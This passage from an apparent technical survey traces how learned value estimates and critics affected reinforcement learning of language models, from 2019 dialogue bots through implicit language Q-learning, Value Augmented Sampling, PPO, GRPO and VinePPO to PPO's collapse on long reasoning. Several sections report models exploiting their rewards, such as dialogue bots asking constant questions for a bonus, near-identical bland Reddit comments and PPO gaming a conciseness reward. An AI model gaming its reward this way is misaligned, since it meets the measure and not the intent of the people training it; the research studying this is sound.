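Jaques and colleagues blame both overestimation and an exploitable reward for the broken dialogue. Different symptoms point to different causes.

The constant questions come mostly from the reward. Any turn with a question word and a question mark earns the full bonus, whatever the user says, so even a model with perfectly accurate value estimates would have been rewarded for asking questions constantly.

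The long replies are harder to explain this way. The paper describes them as another exploit, but none of the seven measures directly rewards the length of the bot's own reply. More likely, the critic overestimated the value of words that continued a reply relative to the token that ended it, although no experiment tested this.

The most plausible source of the broken grammar is the critic's estimates for word combinations that were absent from the data. The reward does not explain the broken grammar either, since the nonsensical "Where did you say to me?" earns the same question bonus as a sensible question and probably gets a worse reaction from the user.

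Another experiment by Jaques and colleagues supports this division. They trained eight models with a KL penalty, each on a single reward. The model trained only on the question bonus got the highest fluency rating of the eight, 4.31, and its quality rating of 2.29 was close to that of the models with the full reward. A model could therefore write fluent text even when its reward was easy to exploit. But the KL penalty both reduces value errors and limits how far a model can exploit a reward, so this comparison cannot show exactly how much damage each cause did. Plain Q-learning without the question bonus would have been a more direct test.

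The dialogue models used the same discount of 0.5 as the melody model, which halved an error with each token it passed back through, so errors over long chains of tokens did not cause the breakdown in language either. This suggests that poor coverage of a large vocabulary can ruin text even when the effective horizon is only a few tokens.

A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), used more data. It trained on 45,179 stored pairs and collected 600 ratings from 80 people, who talked to each bot for at least six turns. The method with a KL penalty and pessimistic targets again did significantly better than existing methods for learning from stored data. In 2022, implicit language Q-learning also learned from stored data, using transformer language models.

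Most of these comparisons were between one form of reinforcement learning and another, but in a footnote to the 2019 paper, Jaques and colleagues also compared their models with the language model before any reinforcement learning. The KL penalty had prevented the collapse that plain Q-learning suffered. The trained models also drew more positive reactions from users, by the paper's own measures, but their quality ratings were no better than the original model's. Jaques and colleagues thought that their rewards did not fully capture what makes a good conversation.

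## Q-learning with value heads on transformer language models, 2022 to 2024

The dialogue models of 2019 used a KL penalty to limit the damage from overestimated training targets. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) instead changed the targets in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. Their method, implicit language Q-learning, also learns from stored text, but its training targets never include the value of a token that nobody wrote. They built it on the smallest version of GPT-2, a transformer, which reads all the earlier tokens directly, unlike a recurrent network.

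### A maximum over recorded tokens

The value network is a GPT-2 with two Q heads and one V head. For each recorded token a, training moves Q(s,a) towards

$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

This target contains no maximum. The preference for good continuations comes from the way V learns. Training moves V(s) towards the value of the token that the data contain at that point, using a lopsided squared error, the expectile loss:

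$$\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\, u^2, \qquad u = \hat{Q}(s,a) - V(s)$$

The symbol 𝟙(u<0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. An error therefore has weight τ when V is too low and 1 − τ when V is too high. At τ = 0.5 the two weights are equal and V settles at the average. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among the recorded tokens.

If one recorded continuation in ten is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0, V converges to 0.10 for τ = 0.5, 0.21 for τ = 0.7, 0.50 for τ = 0.9 and 0.92 for τ = 0.99. The Q heads keep an ordinary squared error, so they still average over the randomness in another speaker's replies. A long prefix usually occurs only once in the data, with a single next token, so in practice the improvement depends on the network generalizing across similar prefixes.

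Two more parts help prevent values that are too high. The Q̂ in the expectile loss comes from a target network, which moves 0.5% of the way towards the trained network at each update. The target network has copies of both Q heads, and V learns from the lower of their estimates. However, both heads use the output of the same transformer, so they can share its errors. Snell and colleagues did not test the method with a single Q head.

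The other guard is an extra term in the loss:

$$-\alpha \log \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

This is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary language-model training, applied to Q-values. It raises the recorded token's value relative to every other token, so tokens absent from the data end up with low values. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, an earlier method for learning from stored data. With a large α, however, the Q-values reflect how common a token is in that context as well as the return it leads to.

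### Values that steer a supervised model

A separate GPT-2, trained by ordinary supervised learning on the same data, supplies the language. At each step the system adds the advantage to that model's log-probabilities, which gives the distribution

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{sup}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta (Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

Here β is the weight on the values, so a larger β moves the policy further from the supervised model, whereas a larger β in the KL penalty keeps it closer. If the supervised model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second token's advantage is 0.3 higher, the second token's probability rises to 0.27 at β = 4, 0.55 at β = 8 and 0.93 at β = 16.

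Errors in the value estimates grow in the same way. At β = 16, overestimating the value of a one-in-a-million token by 0.86 makes it as likely as a near-certain one. A supervised model leaves a little probability on tokens that make no sense, so Snell and colleagues added the cross-entropy term to counter errors that would make those tokens likely.

An alternative is to train a policy on the values with advantage-weighted regression, as the original version of the method for robots does. This repeats supervised training but multiplies each token's loss by the exponential of β times the token's advantage. With an advantage of 0.5, the weight is about 7 at β = 4 and about 3,000 at β = 16, so a few tokens can dominate a batch. On a dialogue task where scores closer to zero are better, the trained policy scored −5.96 at β = 4, −11.75 at β = 8 and −12.11 at β = 16. The supervised model alone scored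 −10.85, which is better than the trained policy at β = 8 and β = 16.

The standard deviation across settings was 2.82 for advantage-weighted training and 0.46 for steering with the same kind of values. Steering also lets a developer change β without retraining, but it requires two networks at generation time.

### Questions about a hidden picture

That dialogue task was Visual Dialogue, in which the model reads a picture's caption and asks another model questions about the picture. The questioner loses 1 point per turn until the conversation gives enough information to pick out the picture from others. Snell and colleagues also tried two harsher rewards. One subtracts 2 points whenever the answer is exactly "yes" or "no", and the other subtracts 2 for a wider range of uninformative answers. The people in the training data asked many yes/no questions, so a model trained to imitate them scores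 badly on both.

| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Wider penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit language Q-learning | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| One-step version (τ = 0.5) | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Supervised, best dialogues only | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Supervised, all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

With the yes/no penalty, conservative Q-learning scored −7.32 and Ψ-learning, the soft-maximum method from the melody and dialogue work, scored −10.05. Ψ-learning was unstable and often produced incomprehensible text, though Snell and colleagues thought more careful tuning might have helped.

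The result for conservative Q-learning is the most informative, because it differed from the new method only by taking the ordinary maximum over the whole vocabulary. Its score also depended heavily on α. With α = 0.1, the score fell from −10.08 at β = 4 to −12.92 at β = 16, so the model did worse the more it relied on the values. With α = 10, it scored about −11.8. Only α = 1 clearly beat the supervised model.

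Despite its name, the one-step version still bootstraps. The only change to training is τ = 0.5, which makes V the average over the recorded tokens. The gap between the first two rows therefore measures the gain from aiming at the better continuations, not the effect of bootstrapping compared with Monte Carlo targets. With the yes/no penalty, the gap is 0.34, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.13. Part of this gap may come from selection, since −5.57 is the best of 12 settings and −5.91 the best of 4. Averaged over all settings, the scores are −6.17 and −6.34. With the wider penalty, the gap is 1.06, which is harder to attribute to selection or noise.

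On the standard reward, all four methods scored about the same because the human questions were already close to optimal. Both versions also tied at the maximum score of 0 on a task of writing non-toxic replies to Reddit comments.

Estimating the value of the best play, rather than typical play, matters most when good openings are usually followed by bad moves. Snell and colleagues constructed such a case with Wordle, a game in which the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. In 45.5% of the recorded games, the player opened with two strong guesses and then repeated them for the remaining turns. Only 9% of the games followed the strong opening with strong play. The one-step version tended to prefer weaker openings, while the full method recognized the strong ones. The difference was smaller on games reconstructed from Twitter posts, where the full method scored −2.13 and the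 one-step version −2.23, with each wrong guess losing 1 point.

The best yes/no result, −5.57, came from always choosing the token with the highest Q, without using the supervised model. In Wordle the same rule lost every game, although the vocabulary was little more than the alphabet. The likely reason is the difference in α, which was 1 for Visual Dialogue and 0.0001 for Wordle. At α = 1 the Q head is partly a language model, whereas at 0.0001 almost nothing corrects the values of letters that players did not choose.

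### High scores from nearly identical comments

The Reddit experiments show that a high reward can come with worse results on other measures. The toxicity reward is 0 for a harmless comment, −5 for a moderately toxic one and −10 for a toxic one. In the table, entropy measures the variety of whole comments, and ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the comments that people wrote.

| Model | Reward | Entropy (nats) | ROUGE-L |
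|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all comments | −3.51 | 138 | 7 |
| Supervised, non-toxic comments only | −0.74 | 81 | 8 |
| Steered, β = 4 | −0.47 | 151 | 8 |
| Steered, β = 8 | −0.12 | 79 | 7 |
| Steered, β = 16 | −0.01 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Steered, β = 32 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.35 |

As β increased to 8, toxicity almost disappeared and overlap did not fall. Gaining the last 0.12 points of reward eliminated nearly all the variety. An entropy of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely comments. Human raters found no toxic comments among 164 at β = 32, but judged the comments at β = 4 more diverse in 282 of 289 comparisons.

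The critic may be accurate here, because a bland stock reply does earn the full reward. On a second Reddit task, which rewarded comments likely to get a positive vote, the best score was 9.83 out of 10 and the entropy was 0.18 nats, so the model wrote nearly the same comment every time.

The one-step version failed differently on that task. When trained on real votes, it learned wrong values, and giving them more weight lowered its score from 6.23 at β = 1 to 0.09 at β = 8, again with an entropy of about zero. It had converged on a reply that the scoring model almost always predicted would be unpopular.

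The drop was smaller in Visual Dialogue. With the yes/no penalty, ROUGE-L was 27 for the supervised model, 25 for both steered versions and 20 for supervised training on the best dialogues. Some drop is unavoidable, because the reward penalises the questions that people asked. ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of repetition. In one sample, the agent asked for the colour of people's shirts and trousers, then asked both questions again. Nobody rated these dialogues for fluency, so it is unclear whether the values or the small model caused the repetition.

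### Why rare tokens get arbitrary values

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, traced the trouble with untried tokens to the design of the Q head. The last layer of such a head has a separate row of weights for every token in the vocabulary:

$$Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot h(s)$$

Here h(s) is the transformer's internal representation of the prefix. Training updates a token's row when that token appears in the data, so a rare token's row hardly moves from its starting point, and its value during generation can be almost anything. The penalty on the spread of values in the 2016 translation critic addressed the same weakness.

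To test this explanation, Han and colleagues put a Q head on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained the head to guide one-sentence summaries. The reward measured whether the source article supported the summary. A bootstrapped target requires the average of Q over the possible next tokens. They computed this average exactly, using the language model's probabilities for all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and compared this method with using only the value of the token the model had sampled.

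The sampled version did much better than the exact average, even though the exact average has less sampling noise. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because sampled tokens are nearly always common ones, which keeps the bad estimates out of the targets. Limiting the choice during generation to the most probable tokens also helped a great deal. The size of the limit made little difference up to about 2,000 tokens, but results got worse beyond that.

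They then split Q into a V head and an advantage head whose outputs start at zero. A token with few updates gets roughly the value of its prefix, so it receives neither a bonus nor a penalty. This worked significantly better than the unsplit Q head, and training the two parts with separate objectives worked better still. Neither version matched a critic that predicts only V.

The V critic avoids the problem because it reads the candidate token as input. Because the token fully determines the next state,

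$$Q(s,a) = V(s \oplus a)$$

where ⊕ means adding the token to the end. A single row of output weights serves every token, and pre-training has already given the transformer a usable representation of rare words. The drawback is that the critic must process each candidate separately, where a Q head values the whole vocabulary at once. Value Augmented Sampling therefore evaluates only the language model's k most probable tokens, for example 20, and gives all the others the average value of those k. Without this average, performance dropped considerably.

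The method freezes the language model and learns its values, so the critic's targets do not shift with a changing policy. Han and colleagues present the resulting formula as the optimum for a given KL limit, but their derivation treats each token choice separately. The exact solution for whole answers would use a soft maximum where they use an average. In effect, the method makes one step of improvement over the original model.

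One step produced clear gains. With GPT-4 as the judge, the guided summaries beat those of the supervised model in 75% of comparisons and those of a PPO-trained model in 60%. They did as well as best-of-128, which writes 128 summaries and keeps the one with the highest reward, and needed at most a sixth of the computation. PPO got a higher reward for conciseness, but the judge preferred the guided summaries, which suggests that PPO had exploited the reward.

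A more accurate critic led to higher reward. When Han and colleagues increased the critic's training data from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, its squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.676 and the reward of the guided text rose from 0.287 to 0.411. Most of their critics used λ = 0.95. Setting λ to 0 made the summaries slightly worse, and a Monte Carlo version gave a worse trade-off between reward and KL divergence on a chat task. A small amount of bootstrapping seems to have helped for answers of this length.

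### Bootstrapped and Monte Carlo values on ten tasks

In *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) compared implicit language Q-learning with regression on the observed returns, a comparison that the one-step version of implicit language Q-learning had left open. They trained Q and V heads on stored episodes with each method and used both sets of values to steer a supervised GPT-2. They scaled the scores so that 50 is the average of the stored episodes and 100 is the best attainable result.

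| Task | Bootstrapped | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, position given | 99.9 | 75.0 |
| Maze, position hidden | 76.3 | 52.4 |
| House navigation, location given | 91.8 | 71.9 |
| House navigation, location hidden | 83.7 | 71.6 |
| Wordle | 97.7 | 94.9 |
| Chess | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Chess endgames | 45.8 | 50.2 |
| Twenty Questions | 82.9 | 87.1 |
| Guess My City | 75.0 | 88.0 |
| Selling a car | 46.3 | 57.2 |

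Bootstrapping did clearly better in the mazes and houses, and Monte Carlo values did better in all three conversation tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping may be harder to scale to complex text. The design of the data may also explain the difference. In the maze, only recorded episodes that began near the goal ever reached it, so a model had to join pieces of different episodes to reach it from further away. Bootstrapping does this by passing value back from one episode to another through the positions they share. Monte Carlo regression cannot, since each target depends on a single episode. The conversation data were not designed this way, so bootstrapping had less of an advantage there, while its errors still affected the results.

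The maze also shows that text alone does not make Q-learning fail. Standard Q-learning solved a version with grid coordinates perfectly, and the score on the text version with the position given was within 0.1 points of that. However, the sentences in the text version follow a few fixed patterns, so almost none of the wording is unfamiliar to the critic.

The model that used Monte Carlo values still produced fluent conversations. Sixteen people rated 59% of its conversations as natural or better, compared with 56% for OpenAI's GPT models, but the difference was not significant. Abdulhai and colleagues did not run the same test on the bootstrapped model.

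PPO, which collected new episodes as it learned, was the best method on both chess tasks and on navigation with the location hidden. In the maze, its performance sometimes improved for a while and then collapsed. Adjusting the KL penalty and adding supervised training did not fix this, and Abdulhai and colleagues did not establish the cause.

### Short replies, small models and later agents

None of these experiments tested values over thousands of tokens of continuous writing. Snell and colleagues used short questions, Reddit comments and five-letter guesses, and limited every sequence to at most 1,024 tokens. Their discount was 0.99 per token, so a reward 100 tokens away counted for 37% of its size. The models in *LMRL Gym* had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Its longest task, a full game of chess, took about 47 moves, and no method matched the average of the stored games. The value-steered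 models made illegal moves about a quarter of the time. The supervised model did just as badly, so the values were not the main cause, though the result fits the idea that errors build up over long sequences.

Later work used larger models and learned values differently. Q-SFT (2024) dropped the added value head and used the language model's own token probabilities as values. In *QLASS*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) kept a value head but did not learn token values by bootstrapping. They argued that the space of possible text is too large for random exploration and that rewards at the end of a task are too rare.

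Their agents, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, shop on a simulated website, run simple science experiments and do household chores in text-based worlds. The agent first attempts each task several times, and its attempts form a tree in which each branch is a complete action, such as opening a fridge. The environment scores the end of each attempt. A program then works backwards from these scores, setting each action's value to its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the highest value among the actions that followed it. A critic learns to predict these values by plain regression.

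The targets still contain a maximum, but it covers only actions that the agent has tried and the environment has scored. The critic's own predictions are never used in the targets, so its errors cannot feed back into its training. When performing a task, the agent proposes two actions at each step and takes the one with the higher predicted value.

On household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the agent with the critic scored 82.8 on average, compared with 67.2 for the supervised agent. Choosing the best of six complete attempts gave 69.4, and PPO scored 29.1. In one task, the supervised agent cooled a lettuce, put it on the counter as instructed, and then kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of steps. The agent with the critic finished the same task and stopped.

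## Why many laboratories dropped learned values, 2022 to 2025

Developers of chat assistants mostly used PPO, which trains a critic to estimate values, but from 2024 on, many laboratories trained without one. They objected to the memory and compute a critic requires, and several groups found evidence that its estimates were poor. Training without a critic can also collapse, so learned value estimates cannot cause every breakdown.

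### PPO with a critic as large as the policy

Around 2022, developers typically trained an assistant in three stages. They fine-tuned a language model on written examples, trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and then used PPO to train the language model to score higher on the reward model. The last stage kept up to four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. The critic was usually as large as the policy, and because it was also being trained, it needed extra memory for the optimizer. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the critic's memory use at 112 GB for a policy with 7 billion parameters.

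OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant of this kind, was a partial exception. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. Reward models with 175 billion parameters were less stable in training, which made them worse starting points for a critic, and a critic of that size would have required much more compute.

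Developers often started the critic from a copy of the reward model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulated human feedback, found that this worked much better than starting from the supervised language model. But a reward model learns to score finished answers, and its outputs at earlier tokens do not predict the final score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) shows that such a critic initially gives negative values to most tokens, but not to the one that ends the answer. Yuan and colleagues later linked this starting point to PPO's collapse on long reasoning.

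### The case that language models do not need a critic

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that the lower noise of bootstrapping helps language models too little to justify its bias. Policies for robots and games start random, so their early updates are noisy and can be destructive. Despite its large vocabulary, a pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates vary much less.

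They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogues with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with every increase in λ. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the results.

Ahmadian and colleagues then simplified PPO step by step. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the model's answer above a reference answer from the dataset. Pythia is another language model about the same size as Llama.

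| Method | Use of a critic | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Bootstrapping | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with λ = 1 | Baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average of rewards | None | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Leave-one-out, 2 answers per prompt | None | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Leave-one-out, 4 answers per prompt | None | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

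The largest gain on Llama, 20.3 points, came from keeping the critic but no longer bootstrapping from it. Replacing the critic with a running average then added 0.3 to 3 points across the three columns. The critic was therefore harmful when the method bootstrapped from it and nearly useless as a baseline. The leave-one-out results are harder to compare with the rest because that method also had more answers to learn from.

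PPO's dialogue answers on Llama had shrunk to an average of 16.5 tokens. Answers averaged 39.1 tokens with λ = 1, and 60.6 with leave-one-out and four answers per prompt. All these answers were short, so the experiments could not show whether updates without a critic remain stable over thousands of tokens.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The leave-one-out method, which Ahmadian and colleagues adopted from a 2019 paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling, has the policy write k answers to one prompt. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

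$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}$$

Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the group's mean score is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.433.

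| Answer | Reward | Leave-one-out advantage | Group-relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 − 1/3 = −0.33 | −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If answer 1 has 500 tokens and 200 of them follow a dead end that the model later abandons, training makes all 500 more likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

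GRPO includes an answer's own reward in the group mean. By itself, this only shrinks every advantage by a quarter in a group of four. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers earn the same reward. For example, a single correct answer among 64 has a group-relative advantage of about 7.9, compared with a leave-one-out advantage of 1.

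The original GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each answer. Each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer. This favours long wrong answers over short ones, so training without a critic can distort answer length too. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, dropped the division by length and by standard deviation, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results.

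### DeepSeek's reasons

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. DeepSeek objected to the critic because it takes a lot of memory and computation, and because it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward. GRPO instead compares answers to the same question, which also suits reward models because they learn from such comparisons. With 64 answers per question, GRPO raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek then used the method for its general models, including the one in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

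*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a model which reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer gives little indication of the final reward. This makes a critic's task harder but not meaningless. If the model usually catches its mistakes, the true value after a mistake is still high. The critic then has to predict whether the model will notice the error, which is harder than recognizing the error.

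They also object that PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token. Longer answers collect more of these penalties, which can discourage the model from reasoning at length. GRPO puts the KL term in the loss instead, but PPO can do the same, and Kazemnejad and colleagues ran it that way.

DeepSeek's comparison suggests that PPO lagged behind GRPO mostly because of the default λ. On MATH, with a model that uses 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the default λ = 0.95 and nearly as well at λ = 1. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO, which needs no critic and no λ tuning.

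Other groups kept the critic. The survey reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project to reproduce this kind of training, found PPO stable with λ and γ both set to 1. With the same settings, PPO clearly outperformed GRPO in Logic-RL, which trained models on logic puzzles. The argument that critics use too many computing resources is also weaker if they can be small. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy using two 1.7-billion-parameter critics. This beat PPO with a full-sized critic, and their design cut peak memory by 20%. They describe the move away from critics as "largely pragmatic".

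### Checking the critic against repeated continuations

Critic-free methods did well even though they give every token the same credit, so either precise credit assignment matters little or PPO's critic was bad at it. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this by measuring the critic's errors. They trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model with PPO on MATH and split its answers into short reasoning steps. At each step, they sampled 256 continuations from the policy. The share that reached the right answer estimates the state's value, with a standard error of about 0.03.

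The critic did well on the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in the true values across the tasks, but the share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and reached only 65%. Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, its accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from random guessing. Averaging the results of a few continuations from each step identified the best one far more often, so the differences between steps were large enough to detect.

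A critic can explain most of the variance by telling easy problems from hard ones, and promising answers from failed ones. To rank possible next steps, it must detect much smaller differences, because most steps barely change the chance of success. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of the answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect the critic had memorized common openings and could not generalize to the more varied text that followed. Researchers made similar measurements on longer answers in 2026.

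VinePPO replaces learned values with estimates made by sampling during training. At the start of each step of a solution, the policy generates nine extra continuations, and their average reward serves as the value. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and all tokens in the step share that advantage. In one example, the task is to find g(4), given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. The model should have solved f(x) = 4, but it calculated f(4). That step got an advantage of −0.6 and the steps after it got 0, so only the mistaken step was penalized.

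VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and leave-one-out on MATH and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table compares it with PPO on MATH.

| Model | Seconds per training step, PPO | Seconds per training step, VinePPO | VinePPO's speed-up in reaching PPO's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | 80 | 380 | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters | 312 | 583 | 1.5 times |

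The PPO runs used λ = 1, the best setting in a search from 0.95 to 1, so the critic's errors made PPO's updates noisier but did not bias them. VinePPO could use the difference between neighbouring values without biasing its updates because its values were correct on average. The comparison therefore shows how much good credit assignment can add, but not that a bad critic ruins training. PPO did diverge at a sampling temperature of 1.0, the highest tested, where the answers were most varied. VinePPO remained stable and learned faster there.

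If steps stay the same size, the number of tokens sampled for continuations grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens in 20 steps, and each continuation ends at about the same total length, so that continuations average about 500 tokens. Nine continuations per step then add about 9 × 20 × 500 = 90,000 tokens. An answer of 10,000 tokens needs about 9 × 200 × 5,000 = 9 million, a hundred times as many. Longer steps reduce the sampling but make the credit less precise. Kazemnejad and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens. On GSM8K, where answers are short, each VinePPO training step was even faster than a PPO training step.

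### Critic-free training that also collapsed

Training can be unstable even without a critic, so a bad critic is not the only cause of instability. The clearest examples come from off-policy training, which laboratories use because generating new answers takes much of the computing time.

Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, had a model write eight answers to each MATH training problem and then trained only on those. For each stored answer y to a problem x, they maximized

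$$R \cdot \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where R is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and |y| is the number of tokens. The second factor is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. No part of the formula estimates a value.

The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers fell together, although training should have made the correct ones more likely. Accuracy dropped sharply after about 14,000 updates. Oh and colleagues attribute this to gradient entanglement, a conflict between updates that arises because right and wrong solutions to the same problem share many symbols, calculations and intermediate steps. Training raises the probability of these shared tokens for the right answer and lowers it for the wrong one. On MATH, the wrong answers had the larger gradients, so the shared tokens became less likely overall. The conflict was weaker on film reviews and assistant dialogues,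 which are shorter.

Their remedy reduces the penalty on a wrong answer before its probability has fallen far. It estimates future probability by extrapolating the policy's movement away from the reference model, and uses that estimate to weight each update. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
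|---|---|
| None | 38.8 |
| Stored answers | 46.3 |
| Stored answers, faster learning-rate decay | 42.7 |
| Stored answers, half the penalty for wrong ones | 45.1 |
| Stored answers, KL penalty | 48.4 |
| Stored answers, future-policy weights | 51.8 |

Neither smaller updates nor a uniformly weaker penalty helped, so the timing of the penalties seems to matter. Applying the new weights only to wrong answers gave 47.9%, while applying them only to correct answers made the model collapse, with an average of 18.6%.

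Training on stored programs led to even more complete failures. Anand, Pachika and colleagues (*Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, 2026) trained six code models on 8,321 Python programs that people had submitted for 609 programming problems. They made ten passes over the data, using leave-one-out advantages rescaled within each group of four. The table shows the percentage of simple Python tasks each model solved on its first attempt, at that model's best learning rate.

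| Model | Before training | Best result | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0 | 48 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 54 | 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 64 | 79 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56 | 57 | 57 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3 | 34 | 11 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The advantages cannot explain this, because they came from recorded rewards and their variance stayed flat. But the variance of the log-probabilities that the models gave to the stored tokens did change. It stayed below 0.12 in runs with very low learning rates, which learned little, and exceeded 3,000 in two runs that ended at zero.

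The models also came to prefer other tokens over the stored ones, in both correct and incorrect programs. Anand and colleagues interpret the shift on correct programs as a growing preference for some correct solutions over others. Gradient entanglement would produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. When the researchers continued training the smallest model on different programs for the same problems, the gap between its preferred tokens and the stored ones started near zero again, and its score rose from 42% to 46%.

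GRPO can fail in the same way when it learns from its own outdated answers. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) varied how old the answers were. Training was stable on fresh answers, but with older ones the policy's entropy fell faster, gradients exploded and training could collapse suddenly. Tokens with negative advantages dominated the updates, partly because the model wrote longer answers to hard questions and often got them wrong. Every token in a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, so longer wrong answers added more of these tokens.

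Clipping added to the problem by slowing the growth of rare but useful tokens. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, a good token that starts at a probability of 0.01 brings no further gain once it reaches 0.012. Raising the upper limit improved performance and countered the loss of entropy. Lowering the lower limit, which lets through more penalties on rare tokens, hurt performance and worsened the loss of entropy. Xi and colleagues therefore adjust both limits during training to keep the contribution of positive tokens above a set share, and this outperformed ordinary GRPO at every level of staleness they tested.

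Value estimates cannot have caused any of these collapses, because none of the systems had a critic. The collapses resulted from the mismatch between the policy and its data, and from penalties that also suppressed useful tokens. PPO faces the same risks when it reuses old answers, so a collapse in such a run is not enough to show that the critic caused it. Liu and colleagues even argue that a good critic makes off-policy training more stable. The evidence against a critic is stronger when changing only λ or the critic's training fixes the run. A higher λ did so in DeepSeek's comparison, and both kinds of change fixed PPO's collapse on long reasoning in 2025.

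## Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning, 2025

When Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance applied standard PPO to long mathematical reasoning, the answers became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell. They attributed the collapse to the critic. In March 2025 they reported that training the critic before the policy prevented the collapse, and that using different values of λ for the critic and the policy improved accuracy further.

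The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a few dozen examples to reason before stating an answer. During reinforcement learning, a program scored only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. There was no KL penalty. The main test was AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. PPO ran with the usual settings for chat assistants, including a critic copied from a reward model and λ = 0.95.

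Since the reward did not depend directly on length, Yuan and colleagues concluded that faulty advantages had shortened the answers. That doesn't quite follow, because a reward for correctness can favour short answers indirectly. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) found in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that one small reasoning model's correct answers to MATH problems averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. But the reward alone cannot explain the collapse, because GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8% on AIME in the ByteDance experiments and PPO scored 5.6%.

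### Low values for unfinished answers

The critic was copied from the reward model, which had learned to score only finished answers. Yuan and colleagues found that the critic gave low values to the beginning of an answer and higher values to later positions. Exact values would show no such trend, because their average over the policy's own answers is the same at every position.

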